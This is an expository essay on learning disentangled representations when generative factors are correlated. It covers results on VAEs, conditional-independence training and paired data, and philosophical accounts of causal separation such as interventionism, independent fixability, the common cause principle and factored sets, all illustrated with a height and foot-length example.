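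On dSprites and MPI3D the gaps are much smaller, and in MPI3D the robot arm's two movements were already somewhat entangled even without correlation. The size of the effect also depends on how one measures reliance on a coordinate. When Träuble and colleagues used mutual information instead of decision trees, the score for the dSprites pair rose from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at the strongest correlation, while the score for the MPI3D pair rose only from 0.49 to 0.54.

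FactorVAE, which penalises total correlation directly, had one of the largest changes in score. On the first Shapes3D variant, its score rose from 0.03 without correlation to 0.48 at σ = 0.2, while β-VAE's rose from 0.08 to 0.38. We would expect this if a penalty on dependence helps when the factors are independent and hurts when they are not. Simon and colleagues also note that VAEs do well on data with well-separated factors and fail when the factors are dependent, though they attribute the successes partly to a bias towards orthogonal effects, which a later section covers.

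Chen and colleagues had earlier concluded from a smaller test on synthetic faces that β-TCVAE could separate correlated factors, but they relied on a single overall disentanglement score. Träuble and colleagues found that as they strengthened the correlation between two factors, the pair became more entangled but overall scores showed no clear trend, probably because such scores average over many factors.

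### Unseen combinations and two repairs

An entangled model may still contain all the necessary information. Träuble and colleagues tested the Shapes3D model described above on images with combinations of size and angle that had practically no chance of appearing in training, such as a very small object seen from a large angle. The model reconstructed them correctly. Its codes for these images also extended the pattern formed by the training codes, so lines of equal size and lines of equal angle continued as a slanted grid into the region the training codes had left empty. Four other models behaved similarly. This evidence comes from selected models and simple images, but it fits the height example, where a person with unusual feet still has a definite size and proportion from which we can calculate both factors.

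If the representation only mixes the two correlated factors linearly, a few labels should be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to find the two entangled coordinates and fit a linear regression from them to the two factors, then replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. At σ = 0.2, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels only reduced it to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the other pairs. Linear regression does not work for a factor such as colour, whose values have no natural order, or when the correlation is spread over more than two coordinates. For colour and size, a small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16.

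The other repair needs no labels. It trains on pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, without specifying which. The program compares the codes of the two images, estimates which coordinates they share, and replaces those coordinates with their average in both codes. Suppose two pictures show people of the same height with feet of different lengths. If the coordinates are height and foot length, only foot length differs between the pictures. If they are size and proportion, both differ, and forcing either to be equal would make the reconstruction worse.

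Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models this way on the three Shapes3D variants. Many achieved a perfect disentanglement score, however strong the correlation was. The pairs preserved the correlation, because when they differed in one of the two correlated factors, its new value came from the narrow range that was normal given the other factor. The researchers then trained another 1,020 models with some pairs that broke the correlation, as an intervention would, and got similar results. These models still had an independent prior, so meeting the constraint from the pairs presumably made them fit the data somewhat less well.

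Paired data also helped in the search for concepts inside language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with a chosen correlation between two concepts, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject. Linear classifiers trained with labels were about equally accurate at correlations up to 0.5, then got worse. A method trained on the differences between paired sentences performed steadily at every correlation, but the classifiers were more accurate until the correlation reached about 0.9.

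Some methods may also cope with correlated factors without pairs or labels. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that rewards parts of a code that can be recombined, by preset rules, into valid images, instead of penalising dependence. On Shapes3D, correlating up to three pairs of factors lowered one disentanglement score only from 0.84 to about 0.80. But that score is an average over all the factors, and Träuble and colleagues found that such averages can hide an entangled pair.

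### Independence fails even with full labels

It would be natural to blame these failures on the lack of labels. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, showed that labels do not solve the problem if we also insist on independence. They considered an encoder with a separate group of coordinates for each labelled factor. Let s₁ and s₂ be the factors and z₁ and z₂ the groups of coordinates meant to encode them. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

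if I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k) for at least one k.

Here I is mutual information and H(s_k) is the entropy of a factor, the amount of information needed to specify it. If the factors are dependent and the codes are independent, at least one code must lack some information about its own factor. Otherwise, z₁ would determine s₁ and z₂ would determine s₂, so any dependence between the factors would also be a dependence between the codes.

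Funke and colleagues illustrated this with two Gaussian factors that have a correlation of 0.8, like height and foot length in our example. The program estimates each factor from a noisy reading, x₁ for height and x₂ for foot length. For each of three training objectives, the table gives the estimate of height and the share of variance explained in the training population and in one where the factors are uncorrelated. The figures are for noise with a tenth of each factor's variance.

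| Objective | Estimate of height | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy, with independent estimates | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, with conditionally independent estimates | x₁, up to rescaling | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When accuracy is the only aim, the height estimate relies partly on the foot reading, because long feet are evidence of a tall person. This helps in the training population but causes errors where the correlation is absent. Requiring the two estimates to be independent makes accuracy much worse in both populations, because the height estimate must then subtract part of the foot reading, which moves it towards a measure of the person's proportions.

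The third objective is the one that Funke and colleagues recommend. It requires the codes to be conditionally independent given either factor:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

Among people who are all exactly 170 cm tall, a code that reads height alone varies only because of noise, and this noise is unrelated to their feet. The height and foot codes are therefore independent within the group. A height estimate that also uses the foot reading will vary with foot length even within the group, so it breaks the condition. Codes for size and proportion break it too, since both depend on foot length among people of the same height. The condition allows dependence that comes from the factors themselves and excludes only the dependence that the codes add.

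To apply this to images, Funke and colleagues trained a second network, much as in FactorVAE, to distinguish real combinations of codes from shuffled ones, but they shuffled only among images with the same label. They tested the method on photographs of celebrities, sampled so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. Most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions for each group in data with the same correlation.

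| Objective | Women not smiling (common) | Men smiling (common) | Women smiling (rare) | Men not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| With independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| With conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Conditional independence halved the errors on men who were not smiling but about doubled them on the common groups. Full independence did about as well on the rare groups, but its error rate on the common groups was roughly 25%.

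The conditional method requires us to specify the factors in advance and label at least some of the images, so it can't discover height and foot length in unlabelled pictures. The shuffling also works only for factors with discrete categories, and the labels have to be fine enough. If we labelled people only as tall or short, the taller people within the "tall" group would still tend to have longer feet, and enforcing independence within that group would again destroy real information about height.

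In *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, Hu and Chen (2026) tested methods on telling odd digits from even ones when particular digits tended to have particular colours. When they reversed the correlations at test time, Funke and colleagues' method was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training with labels. Hu and Chen's own method, which estimates the hidden sub-types by clustering and conditions on those instead, reached 85.2%. They built this dataset to contain hidden sub-types, which made it a hard case for Funke and colleagues' method. On a dataset of machine faults, that method scored 78.8%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary training.

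### Should a model encode the correlations it sees?

Träuble and colleagues themselves raise the objection that treating such correlations as a problem mistakes a real feature of the world for an error. Tall people do have longer feet, and a model that learns size and proportion has learned something true.

The objection is right for compression. If we could store only one number per person, storing size would preserve 90% of the total variance in height and foot length, while storing height would preserve 82%.

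Using the correlation is also right for prediction on similar data. If a person's feet are outside the picture, their height is the best available guide to foot length, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces the typical error from 1.5 cm to 0.9 cm. The celebrity photographs show the same advantage. If half the faces are male and half are smiling, the error rates in the table imply that training for accuracy alone gives about 8% errors overall in the correlated data, compared with 10% for conditional independence and 25% for full independence. So even when using the correlation helps, making the codes independent is a poor way to use it.

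The balance between accuracy alone and conditional independence changes with the population. If the error rates within each group stayed the same but all four groups were equally common, accuracy alone would give about 23% errors and conditional independence about 16%. Such shifts are common. In the Bangladeshi footprint data, the highest correlation with height falls from 0.79 among all adults to 0.51 among women alone.

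Size and proportion also make it awkward to edit a single factor. To lengthen someone's feet without changing their height, a user would have to raise size and lower proportion by exactly matching amounts. Träuble and colleagues suggest that a good model should be able to represent a change in foot length alone. An animator or shoe designer would want separate factors in order to make that kind of edit.

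Encoding the correlation can also make decisions unfair. Suppose a decision should depend on one factor but not on a correlated, sensitive one, such as sex. If the two factors share coordinates, a system that uses the code for the permitted factor also uses the sensitive one. Träuble and colleagues scored unfairness by how much predictions of one correlated factor depended on the other, and the score rose with the strength of the correlation. Training on pairs reduced it sharply, in some cases to zero. Outcomes can still be unequal when the coordinates are separate. A rule that selects people only for long feet would select more tall people than short ones wherever foot length and height are correlated.

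Funke and colleagues point out that their approach requires knowing in advance which correlations to ignore. But a model can separate factors and still keep the correlation between them. For example, it can have one coordinate for height and another for foot length, and store their joint distribution separately. It can then use height to predict the length of hidden feet, and a user can still change either coordinate alone. If the population changes, the model only has to relearn the joint distribution.

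## What makes two factors causally separate?

Height and foot length are correlated, but they are arguably separate factors because someone could change either one alone. Philosophers of causation have worked out what "could change" should mean, and their condition does not depend on how often particular values occur together.

### Setting a variable from outside

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher James Woodward assumes an *interventionist* account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would reliably change Y. On this account, causes and effects are variables, such as a person's height, rather than things, such as a person.

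Not every way of changing a variable counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions. If we want to know whether height affects foot length, an intervention on height must

- fix height by itself, so that genes and nutrition no longer affect it;
- have no effect on foot length except through height;
- not result from anything that affects foot length by another route;
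- leave the other causes of foot length unchanged.

Surgery on the leg bones would qualify if the surgeon picked patients at random and brought each one to a chosen height. A hormone that made the whole body grow would not, because it would lengthen the feet directly. Surgery that men chose more often than women would not qualify either, because sex also affects foot length.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(h) for an intervention that sets height to h. P(f | h) is the distribution of foot length among people who happen to have height h, while P(f | do(h)) is the distribution after an intervention sets people's height to h. In the invented population from earlier, where foot length averages 25 cm and has a correlation of 0.8 with height, people who are 180 cm tall have feet averaging 26.2 cm. If surgeons changed the height of a random sample of adults to 180 cm, the adults' feet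 would still average 25 cm.

### Independent fixability

Woodward's condition comes from a debate about which variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other. Saying "hello" does not cause saying "hello" loudly, because the two overlap. Philosophers have usually explained such cases by logical connections or part-whole relations. Woodward instead proposes a test based on interventions, called *independent fixability*. A set of variables passes exactly when an intervention could set any one of them to each value it can take on its own, while independent interventions set every other variable to "any of its individually possible values". This makes the earlier definition of causal separation precise.

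The two greetings don't meet the condition, because nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". Height and foot length meet it, even if human biology rules out some combinations, because Woodward does not limit "possible" to what is causally possible. He excludes a combination only if it conflicts with logic, mathematics, the meanings of the variables, or certain structural assumptions about which states a system can have. The condition therefore differs from factorised support, which depends on which combinations occur.

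His main example is the nerve cell. The voltage across the cell's membrane affects the conductance of channels in the membrane, or how easily ions pass through them, and the flow of ions in turn changes the voltage. The voltage and the conductances are separately fixable, even though they depend heavily on each other in an undisturbed cell and the channels are parts of the membrane. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed this experimentally with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels do. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady.

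Woodward calls the condition a first pass and acknowledges that it relies on an unexplained notion of possibility. This omission hardly matters for height and foot length, but it will matter for attributes such as race.

### Three ways for separate factors to become correlated

Separately fixable factors can be correlated for at least three reasons. In the graphs below, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

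| Source of correlation | Causal graph | What an intervention does |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | height ← genes → foot length | Setting either factor leaves the other unchanged |
| One factor causes the other | pole height → shadow length | Setting the pole's height changes the shadow, but setting the shadow's length leaves the pole unchanged |
| Selection | height → club membership ← foot length | Setting either factor leaves the other unchanged, but can change who belongs to the club |

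If genes are a common cause of height and another trait, intervening on height removes the arrow from genes to height, and the correlation between the two traits disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather.

In an old example from the philosophy of explanation, a flagpole of height h on level ground casts a shadow of length h/tan(a), where a is the sun's angle above the horizon. We can calculate any one of these quantities from the other two, so the formula alone does not show what causes what. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, finds the causal direction by considering interventions. Cutting the pole in half also halves its shadow. Blocking the sunlight with a barrier removes the shadow but does not change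 the pole's height or the sun's position.

Selection can produce a correlation between factors that have no causal connection, just as burglaries and earthquakes became dependent once the alarm had gone off. Suppose height and foot length were independent, half of all people were tall, and half had long feet. A swimming club admits anyone who is tall or has long feet. Half of its tall members have long feet, but all of its short members do, so the two factors are negatively correlated within the club.

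If the club could reassign its members' heights at random, two thirds of the tall members and two thirds of the short ones would have long feet, and the correlation would vanish. But if someone reassigned heights in the whole population before the club admitted anyone, the correlation would reappear in the club, although nobody's feet had changed. An experimenter who then studied only club members could wrongly conclude that height affects foot length.

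### Factors that share causes but do not affect each other

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, brought this way of thinking into work on disentanglement. Earlier definitions had mostly concerned the learned coordinates. They began instead with the process that produces the data, and called it disentangled if it has the form

C ← N_C

Gᵢ ← fᵢ(Cᵢ, Nᵢ) for each factor Gᵢ

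X ← g(G, N_X).

C stands for the shared causes, Cᵢ for those that affect factor Gᵢ, and X for the observation. The N terms are random influences that are independent of one another, an assumption that the next section examines. No factor appears in another factor's equation, so factors can share causes but cannot cause one another.

In their example, a robot handles objects that came from 3D printers, and some shapes are available only in certain colours. Shape and colour are then correlated, but repainting an object does not change its shape. Suter and colleagues proved that, in any process of this form,

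p(gᵢ | do(gⱼ)) = p(gᵢ),

which in general differs from p(gᵢ | gⱼ). They also proved that the factors are independent once we hold the shared causes C fixed, and generally become dependent again once we know the observation X, for the same reason that height and foot length were dependent within the swimming club.

Height and foot length fit this definition if their correlation comes entirely from shared causes such as genes and nutrition. A flagpole's height and the length of its shadow do not fit, because the height affects the shadow, but they can still be independently fixable. Someone could use screens and extra lamps to make the dark strip on the ground any length, whatever the height of the pole. However, if "shadow" is defined as whatever the pole casts in unobstructed sunlight, its length follows from the pole's height and the sun's angle, so the three cannot all be set separately.

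The advantage of the stricter definition is that a user can change one factor without affecting the rest, because no factor causes another. With causally linked factors, the user must also hold the others in place. But the stricter definition excludes pairs that most people would want to represent separately, such as a lamp and its shadow. Moving a real lamp moves its shadow, yet an animator may want a separate control for each. Independent fixability suits that purpose better because it allows causally linked pairs.

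### Independent mechanisms and dependent variables

Causal models involve another kind of independence, between the mechanisms that produce the variables. A mechanism is the way a variable depends on its direct causes. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) treat the principle of *independent causal mechanisms* as a key part of learning causal relations from data. According to this principle, the mechanisms in a system do not influence one another, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

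Altitude and temperature are a simple case. Higher places are generally colder, so the two variables are dependent. We can write their joint distribution as

p(altitude, temperature) = p(altitude) · p(temperature | altitude).

The first term describes how much land lies at each height, which depends on geology. The second describes how air cools with height, which depends on atmospheric physics. Surveying a country's hills does not show how fast its air cools with height, and levelling a hill would not change that rate.

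Suppose that in two countries the average temperature is 15 °C at sea level and falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre, with random local variation of about 2 °C. Altitudes average 1 km with a standard deviation of 0.5 km in the mountainous country, and 0.2 km with a standard deviation of 0.1 km in the flat one. If all the distributions are roughly Gaussian, the correlation between altitude and temperature is −0.85 in the mountainous country and −0.31 in the flat one, even though the mechanism is the same in both.

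If we instead factorise the distribution as p(temperature) · p(altitude | temperature), both terms differ between the countries, whereas only p(altitude) changes in the causal factorisation. For example, at 5 °C the likely altitude is about 1.4 km in the mountainous country and only 0.3 km in the flat one.

Suter and colleagues present their definition as an expression of the same principle, since someone could alter each factor's mechanism without affecting the other factors. But the principle also covers factors that cause one another, so it does not specifically support their stricter requirement. It is also an assumption about the world. Woodward regards this kind of independence and invariance as ordinary empirical features that many systems have, but that nothing guarantees in every case. For example, an engineer who designed a heating system specifically for high towns would link the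 landscape to the way temperature depends on it.

### Total cholesterol and other defined variables

It is sometimes unclear exactly what setting a variable involves. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) discusses a standard example. In an imaginary trial, diets keep one group of patients at a high level of total cholesterol and another at a medium level, and the second group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. We can't conclude that lowering total cholesterol by that amount prevents heart disease, because in this example one of its two main components, low-density lipoprotein (LDL), raises the risk, while the other, high-density lipoprotein (HDL), lowers it.

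Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's risk of heart disease in per cent is 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL. Someone with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 80 has a total cholesterol of 200 and a risk of 14%. The total can fall to 180 in many ways. If LDL falls to 100 and HDL stays at 80, the risk drops to 12%. If LDL rises to 150 and HDL falls to 30, the risk rises to 22%. Setting total cholesterol to 180 therefore has no definite effect on heart disease.

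HDL, LDL and total cholesterol also fail independent fixability. If the total is the sum of HDL and LDL, it must be 200 when HDL is 80 and LDL is 120. Leaving out LDL does not fully solve the problem, because the total cannot be 70 when HDL is 80. HDL and LDL pass as a pair, so the test supports using them rather than the total.

The same reasoning applies to height and foot length. Suppose a program described people by the sum and difference of these two measurements, much like the size and proportion coordinates that total correlation favoured. A sum of 100 cm is possible for a small child, and a difference of 145 cm is possible for an adult, but nobody could have both because their foot length would be −22.5 cm. Independent fixability therefore rules out this entangled pair without any information about the population.

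Totals and averages can be good causal variables. The temperature of a gas summarises the motions of its molecules, and many different arrangements of these motions give the same temperature. Woodward accepts temperature as a cause because nearly all of these arrangements have the same effect on pressure. He requires this of any such summary, and total cholesterol does not meet the requirement for heart disease. Dong adds that total cholesterol might meet it for another outcome, so a variable's suitability depends on the causal question.

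Statistical adjustment does not solve the problem with total cholesterol either. Dong points out that changing the total while holding HDL fixed means changing LDL, and he proposes replacing the total with its components. Woodward similarly excludes certain combinations from the test for causation. Baetu reports in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* that, for Woodward, we should not judge the effect of LDL by asking what would happen if LDL changed while both HDL and total cholesterol stayed the same.

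Baetu objects that the cholesterol sum is not simply a definition. It is an empirical question whether all the cholesterol in blood is in one of these two forms, and a formula that doctors use to estimate LDL also includes a term for triglycerides, another kind of blood fat. He is right that laboratory measurements do not have to satisfy the two-part sum. If there is a third component, someone could change the total while HDL and LDL stayed fixed. But the total would still be the sum of all three, so the problem would return once the third component was added to the list. His objection does show that we may need facts about the world to tell which variables are related by definition.

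### Attributes that nobody can set

Interventions do not have to be feasible. No one can move the moon, and any process that did might also disturb the tides directly, for example by bringing another massive body near the Earth. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia counts the moon's gravity as a cause of the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to calculate how the tides would change if only the moon's pull were different.

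Cases are harder when it is unclear what the change would be. We can write down a variable with the values "raven", "kitten" and "lizard", but we have no coherent idea of turning a particular raven into a kitten. On a purely formal view of interventions, this does not matter, because we can always replace one value in an equation with another. On the alternative view, an intervention must be possible in some substantial sense, so the variable is unsuitable. Independent fixability belongs with the second view, since it depends on which settings are possible.

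The statistician Paul Holland was much stricter and counted only treatments, such as drugs or diets, as causes. Dong considers this too strict because it excludes attributes such as mass and chemical composition, whose effects scientists study successfully. Dong is more cautious about race. People disagree about whether race is biological, social or both, so "changing someone's race" might mean changing their genes, their upbringing or how other people treat them. These changes would have different effects, and more data would not settle which is the right one.

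The problem also affects image datasets. In the celebrity photographs that Funke and colleagues used, one of the two factors was the label "male". To change only that factor in a picture, someone would have to decide whether hair length, jaw shape and clothing should change too. Until they decide, there is no definite answer to whether being male can be fixed separately from those features. "Smiling" is much less of a problem, since the person in the picture could have smiled.

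### Does separation depend on the variables we start with?

Independent fixability rules out the sum and difference of height and foot length, but it still allows more than one description. Height and the ratio of foot length to height also meet the criterion, because any positive height can go with any positive ratio. However, the ratio depends on both original factors.

Clean interventions, meaning those that change one variable and leave the other alone, can't by themselves tell us which of the two descriptions to choose. Which interventions are clean depends on the variables we have already chosen. Suppose someone is 170 cm tall with feet 25 cm long, a ratio of 0.147. Leg surgery that adds 10 cm to their height leaves the feet at 25 cm and lowers the ratio to 0.139. It is clean if our variables are height and foot length, but not if they are height and ratio. A hormone that added the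 same 10 cm by enlarging the whole body in proportion would lengthen the feet to 26.5 cm and leave the ratio at 0.147. That would be clean for height and ratio, but not for height and foot length.

Critics of interventionism have raised this problem in general form. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that the account lacks effective constraints on its variables, so it can't explain why the more abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best. Dong, who is sympathetic to the account, agrees that standard causal models define interventions relative to a set of variables and provide no procedure for checking whether the set is suitable.

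Interventionists can reply that the choice of variables does not change the facts. Both descriptions of the surgery imply that the patient ends up 180 cm tall with feet 25 cm long, and both descriptions of the hormone imply feet 26.5 cm long. The descriptions differ only in which change counts as a change in height alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about circularity. To check that the surgery is a proper intervention, we need to know that it does not act directly on the feet, but we don't need to know whether height affects foot length, so we can learn that from the experiment.

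Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, but later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. Parkkinen (2022), in *Variable relativity of causation is good*, argues that Woodward should have kept it, because the theory is meant to provide causal concepts that help people reason about how to manipulate things.

This is a good answer to the charge that causal claims are arbitrary, but it doesn't identify a single correct set of factors. Identifying one requires further information, such as which processes exist and which changes we want to make. Woodward suggests that a summary variable should correspond to something we can measure or manipulate as a unit, as a heat bath changes the temperature of a whole gas, though he admits that he doesn't know how to state this constraint precisely. In the case of feet, surgeons can operate on the legs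 alone and shoemakers need to know the length of the foot, and both are reasons to prefer height and foot length. But an artist who wants to enlarge a figure without distorting it has a reason to prefer height and the ratio.

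## Are correlated factors built from independent causes?

Genes and nutrition affect both height and foot length, which is probably the main reason the two are correlated. This suggests a defence of independence as a criterion. If every correlation has a causal source, then correlated factors come from deeper variables that are independent of one another. Searching for independent coordinates would then be a sound method, but it would find the sources of height and foot length rather than height and foot length themselves.

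### The common cause principle

The main premise comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's posthumous *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the exact conditions. If events A and B happen together more often than chance would predict, so that p(A and B) > p(A)p(B), then according to the principle, either one causes the other or they have an earlier common cause C that makes both more likely. In the second case, A and B are conditionally independent given C, and also given its absence.

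Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights. Given whether the food is tainted, the two illnesses are independent. Each actor is ill on 17% of nights overall, so if the illnesses were independent overall, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights. They are both ill on 7.3% of nights (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1²), and the tainted food explains the whole difference.

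Structural causal models extend this idea to any number of variables. In the version that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, describe, each variable has an equation

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for its direct causes within the model and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything else that affects it. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, which most researchers assume to be independent of one another. The N terms in Suter and colleagues' definition of a disentangled process are noise terms of this kind. Under that assumption, even strongly correlated variables are functions of independent ones.

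### Several sets of noise terms for the same people

Let e₁ and e₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that, in standard units,

height = e₁

foot length = 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂.

Foot length then has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with height, as in the earlier example. The noise terms are easy to recover, since e₁ is height and e₂ is the relative foot length from that example, (foot length − 0.8 × height)/0.6.

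We can also write the equations in the opposite order, with a new pair of independent noise terms:

foot length = d₁

height = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂.

Now d₁ is foot length and d₂ is height relative to other people with the same foot length. Substituting the first pair of equations into the second gives d₁ = 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂ and d₂ = 0.6e₁ − 0.8e₂. This is a reflection, so it turns one pair of independent standard Gaussians into another. Both models give the same distribution of heights and foot lengths, so no amount of Gaussian data from this population can distinguish between them.

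A third model has a common cause, g, which we can call growth, and separate noise terms n₁ and n₂:

height = 0.894g + 0.447n₁

foot length = 0.894g + 0.447n₂.

This gives the same distribution again. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that passive observation of two variables cannot distinguish these three causal structures without further assumptions. However, the models predict different results for interventions. The table shows these predictions for someone 180 cm tall with feet 26.2 cm long, which in standard units is a height of 1 and a foot length of 0.8.

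| Model | Noise terms for this person | Effect of adding 10 cm to height | Effect of adding 1.5 cm to foot length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height affects foot length | e₁ = 1, e₂ = 0 | Feet grow by 1.2 cm | None on height |
| Foot length affects height | d₁ = 0.8, d₂ = 0.6 | None on feet | Height grows by 8 cm |
| Growth affects both | Not recoverable | None on feet | None on height |

As with Darmois's recipe, each recoverable pair replaces one of the two factors with a relative measurement, so neither pair is (1, 0.8), the person's height and foot length.

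The growth model is the most plausible of the three for adults, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with the defence. It produces two measurements from three independent noise terms, so nobody could recover all three from a picture, however clear. The best estimate of g is proportional to height plus foot length, which is the size coordinate from the earlier example and accounts for 89% of the variance in g. The defence is partly right, because a program that found size and proportion would have come close to finding the shared cause. But the proportion coordinate depends only on the difference between n₁ and n₂, so it recovers neither.

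Non-Gaussian noise would make the first two models easier to tell apart. If e₁ and e₂ were independent and non-Gaussian, the result for linear mixtures would apply, and d₁ and d₂ would be dependent. A program could then identify e₁ and e₂, but it would still not have found foot length, because independence gives no reason to choose 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂ over 0.5e₁ + 0.87e₂ or any other mixture. The noise terms are also as awkward for editing as size and proportion. To change height alone, an animator would have to lower e₂ by 1.33 for every unit added to e₁.

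### Why expect the noise to be independent?

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen list independent noise as an explicit assumption, because it rules out any unmeasured variable that affects two or more measured ones. If a model of height and foot length leaves out nutrition, its noise terms will be correlated. The natural remedy is to add nutrition, then other shared causes, until the remaining influences are unrelated.

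But we expect unrelated influences to be statistically independent only because we already accept something like Reichenbach's common cause principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about a theorem of Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma. They proved that if the noise terms are independent and there are no causal loops, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. This condition implies the principle, but the encyclopedia argues that it cannot justify the principle, because the two rest on comparable assumptions. Structural causal models therefore express the defence precisely but give it no separate support.

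The principle also has possible counterexamples. Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory that starts a chancy process with an 80% chance of producing a useful chemical, and that releases a pollutant whenever it succeeds. Once the process has started, both substances appear together 80% of the time, whereas conditional independence would require 64%. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists, which is a good reply if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but not if it is meant to be a truth about the concept of causation. In Elliott Sober's example, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated across years without any apparent causal connection. Defenders answer that successive years are not independent samples from a stable distribution. But the same is true of successive days in the theatre company, since an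 actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

Selection is another exception. In the swimming club described earlier, height and foot length were correlated among members although neither affected the other and they had no common cause. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concluded that the principle "does not appear to be universally valid".

The principle is probably true for height and foot length, so these exceptions matter less than how little it tells us. The 2020 entry reports a proof that, for any correlation, we can add a hidden variable that meets Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause. No data could therefore refute the principle unless we required more of a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* also notes that meeting the conditions doesn't make something a common cause.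 Darmois's construction raises the same difficulty, because it produces independent variables from almost any continuous data. If we can always construct independent sources, we need a way to tell which ones reflect how the data arose.

### Factors, histories and the XOR example

Garrabrant's finite factored sets, introduced earlier as one meaning of "orthogonal", offer a way to do this. We can think of a basic factor as a question that sorts possible outcomes by their answers. A factorisation is a list of questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one outcome.

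Two bits, X and Y, have the possible outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let V be X XOR Y, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Garrabrant lists the only four factorisations of a set of four outcomes. The basic factors can be X and Y, X and V, Y and V, or a single factor with four values.

A variable's history is the set of basic factors needed to determine it. If the basic factors are X and Y, the history of X is {X} and the history of V is {X, Y}. These histories overlap, so X and V are not orthogonal in Garrabrant's sense, whereas X and Y are. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the theory, calls this kind of orthogonality *structural independence*, which is a clearer name here because it avoids confusion with perpendicular effects.

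A probability distribution *factorises* if the basic factors are independent under it. By Garrabrant's theorem, two variables are structurally independent if and only if they are statistically independent in every distribution that factorises. The theorem also has a version for conditional independence, but conditioning on new information can enlarge a variable's history. For example, once we know that the two bits X and Y match, the history of X becomes {X, Y}, because neither bit can change without the other.

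The earlier example of two coins showed why the word "every" matters, and a formula makes the point exact. Let p be the probability that X is 1 and q the probability that Y is 1, with X and Y independent. Then

Cov(X, V) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

For two-valued variables, zero covariance implies independence. X and V are therefore independent if q is exactly 0.5 or X is constant, and dependent otherwise.

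| Chance that X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 | Chance that V = 1 when X = 0 | Chance that V = 1 when X = 1 | X and V independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 70% | 30% | No |

X and V become dependent only if Y is biased. (Garrabrant and colleagues give X a 51% bias in their illustration, but that would leave X and V independent.) X and Y stay independent whatever their biases. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for his Alignment Newsletter, calls the independence of X and V in the fair-coin case "accidental". It requires Y to be exactly fair, while the independence of X and Y comes from the structure of the process.

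### What several populations can show

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that two variables are structurally independent if they are independent in one factorising distribution and in all those sufficiently close to it, so we don't have to check every distribution. This is because independence can be written as a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. In the XOR example, 1 − 2q is zero at q = 1/2 but not at nearby values, so the variables are not structurally independent.

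In practice, this means comparing populations in which the basic factors have different distributions, and the differences need to be fairly large. If X is fair and q is 0.51, the chance that V is 1 changes only from 51% to 49% when X changes, and a standard test would need about 20,000 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

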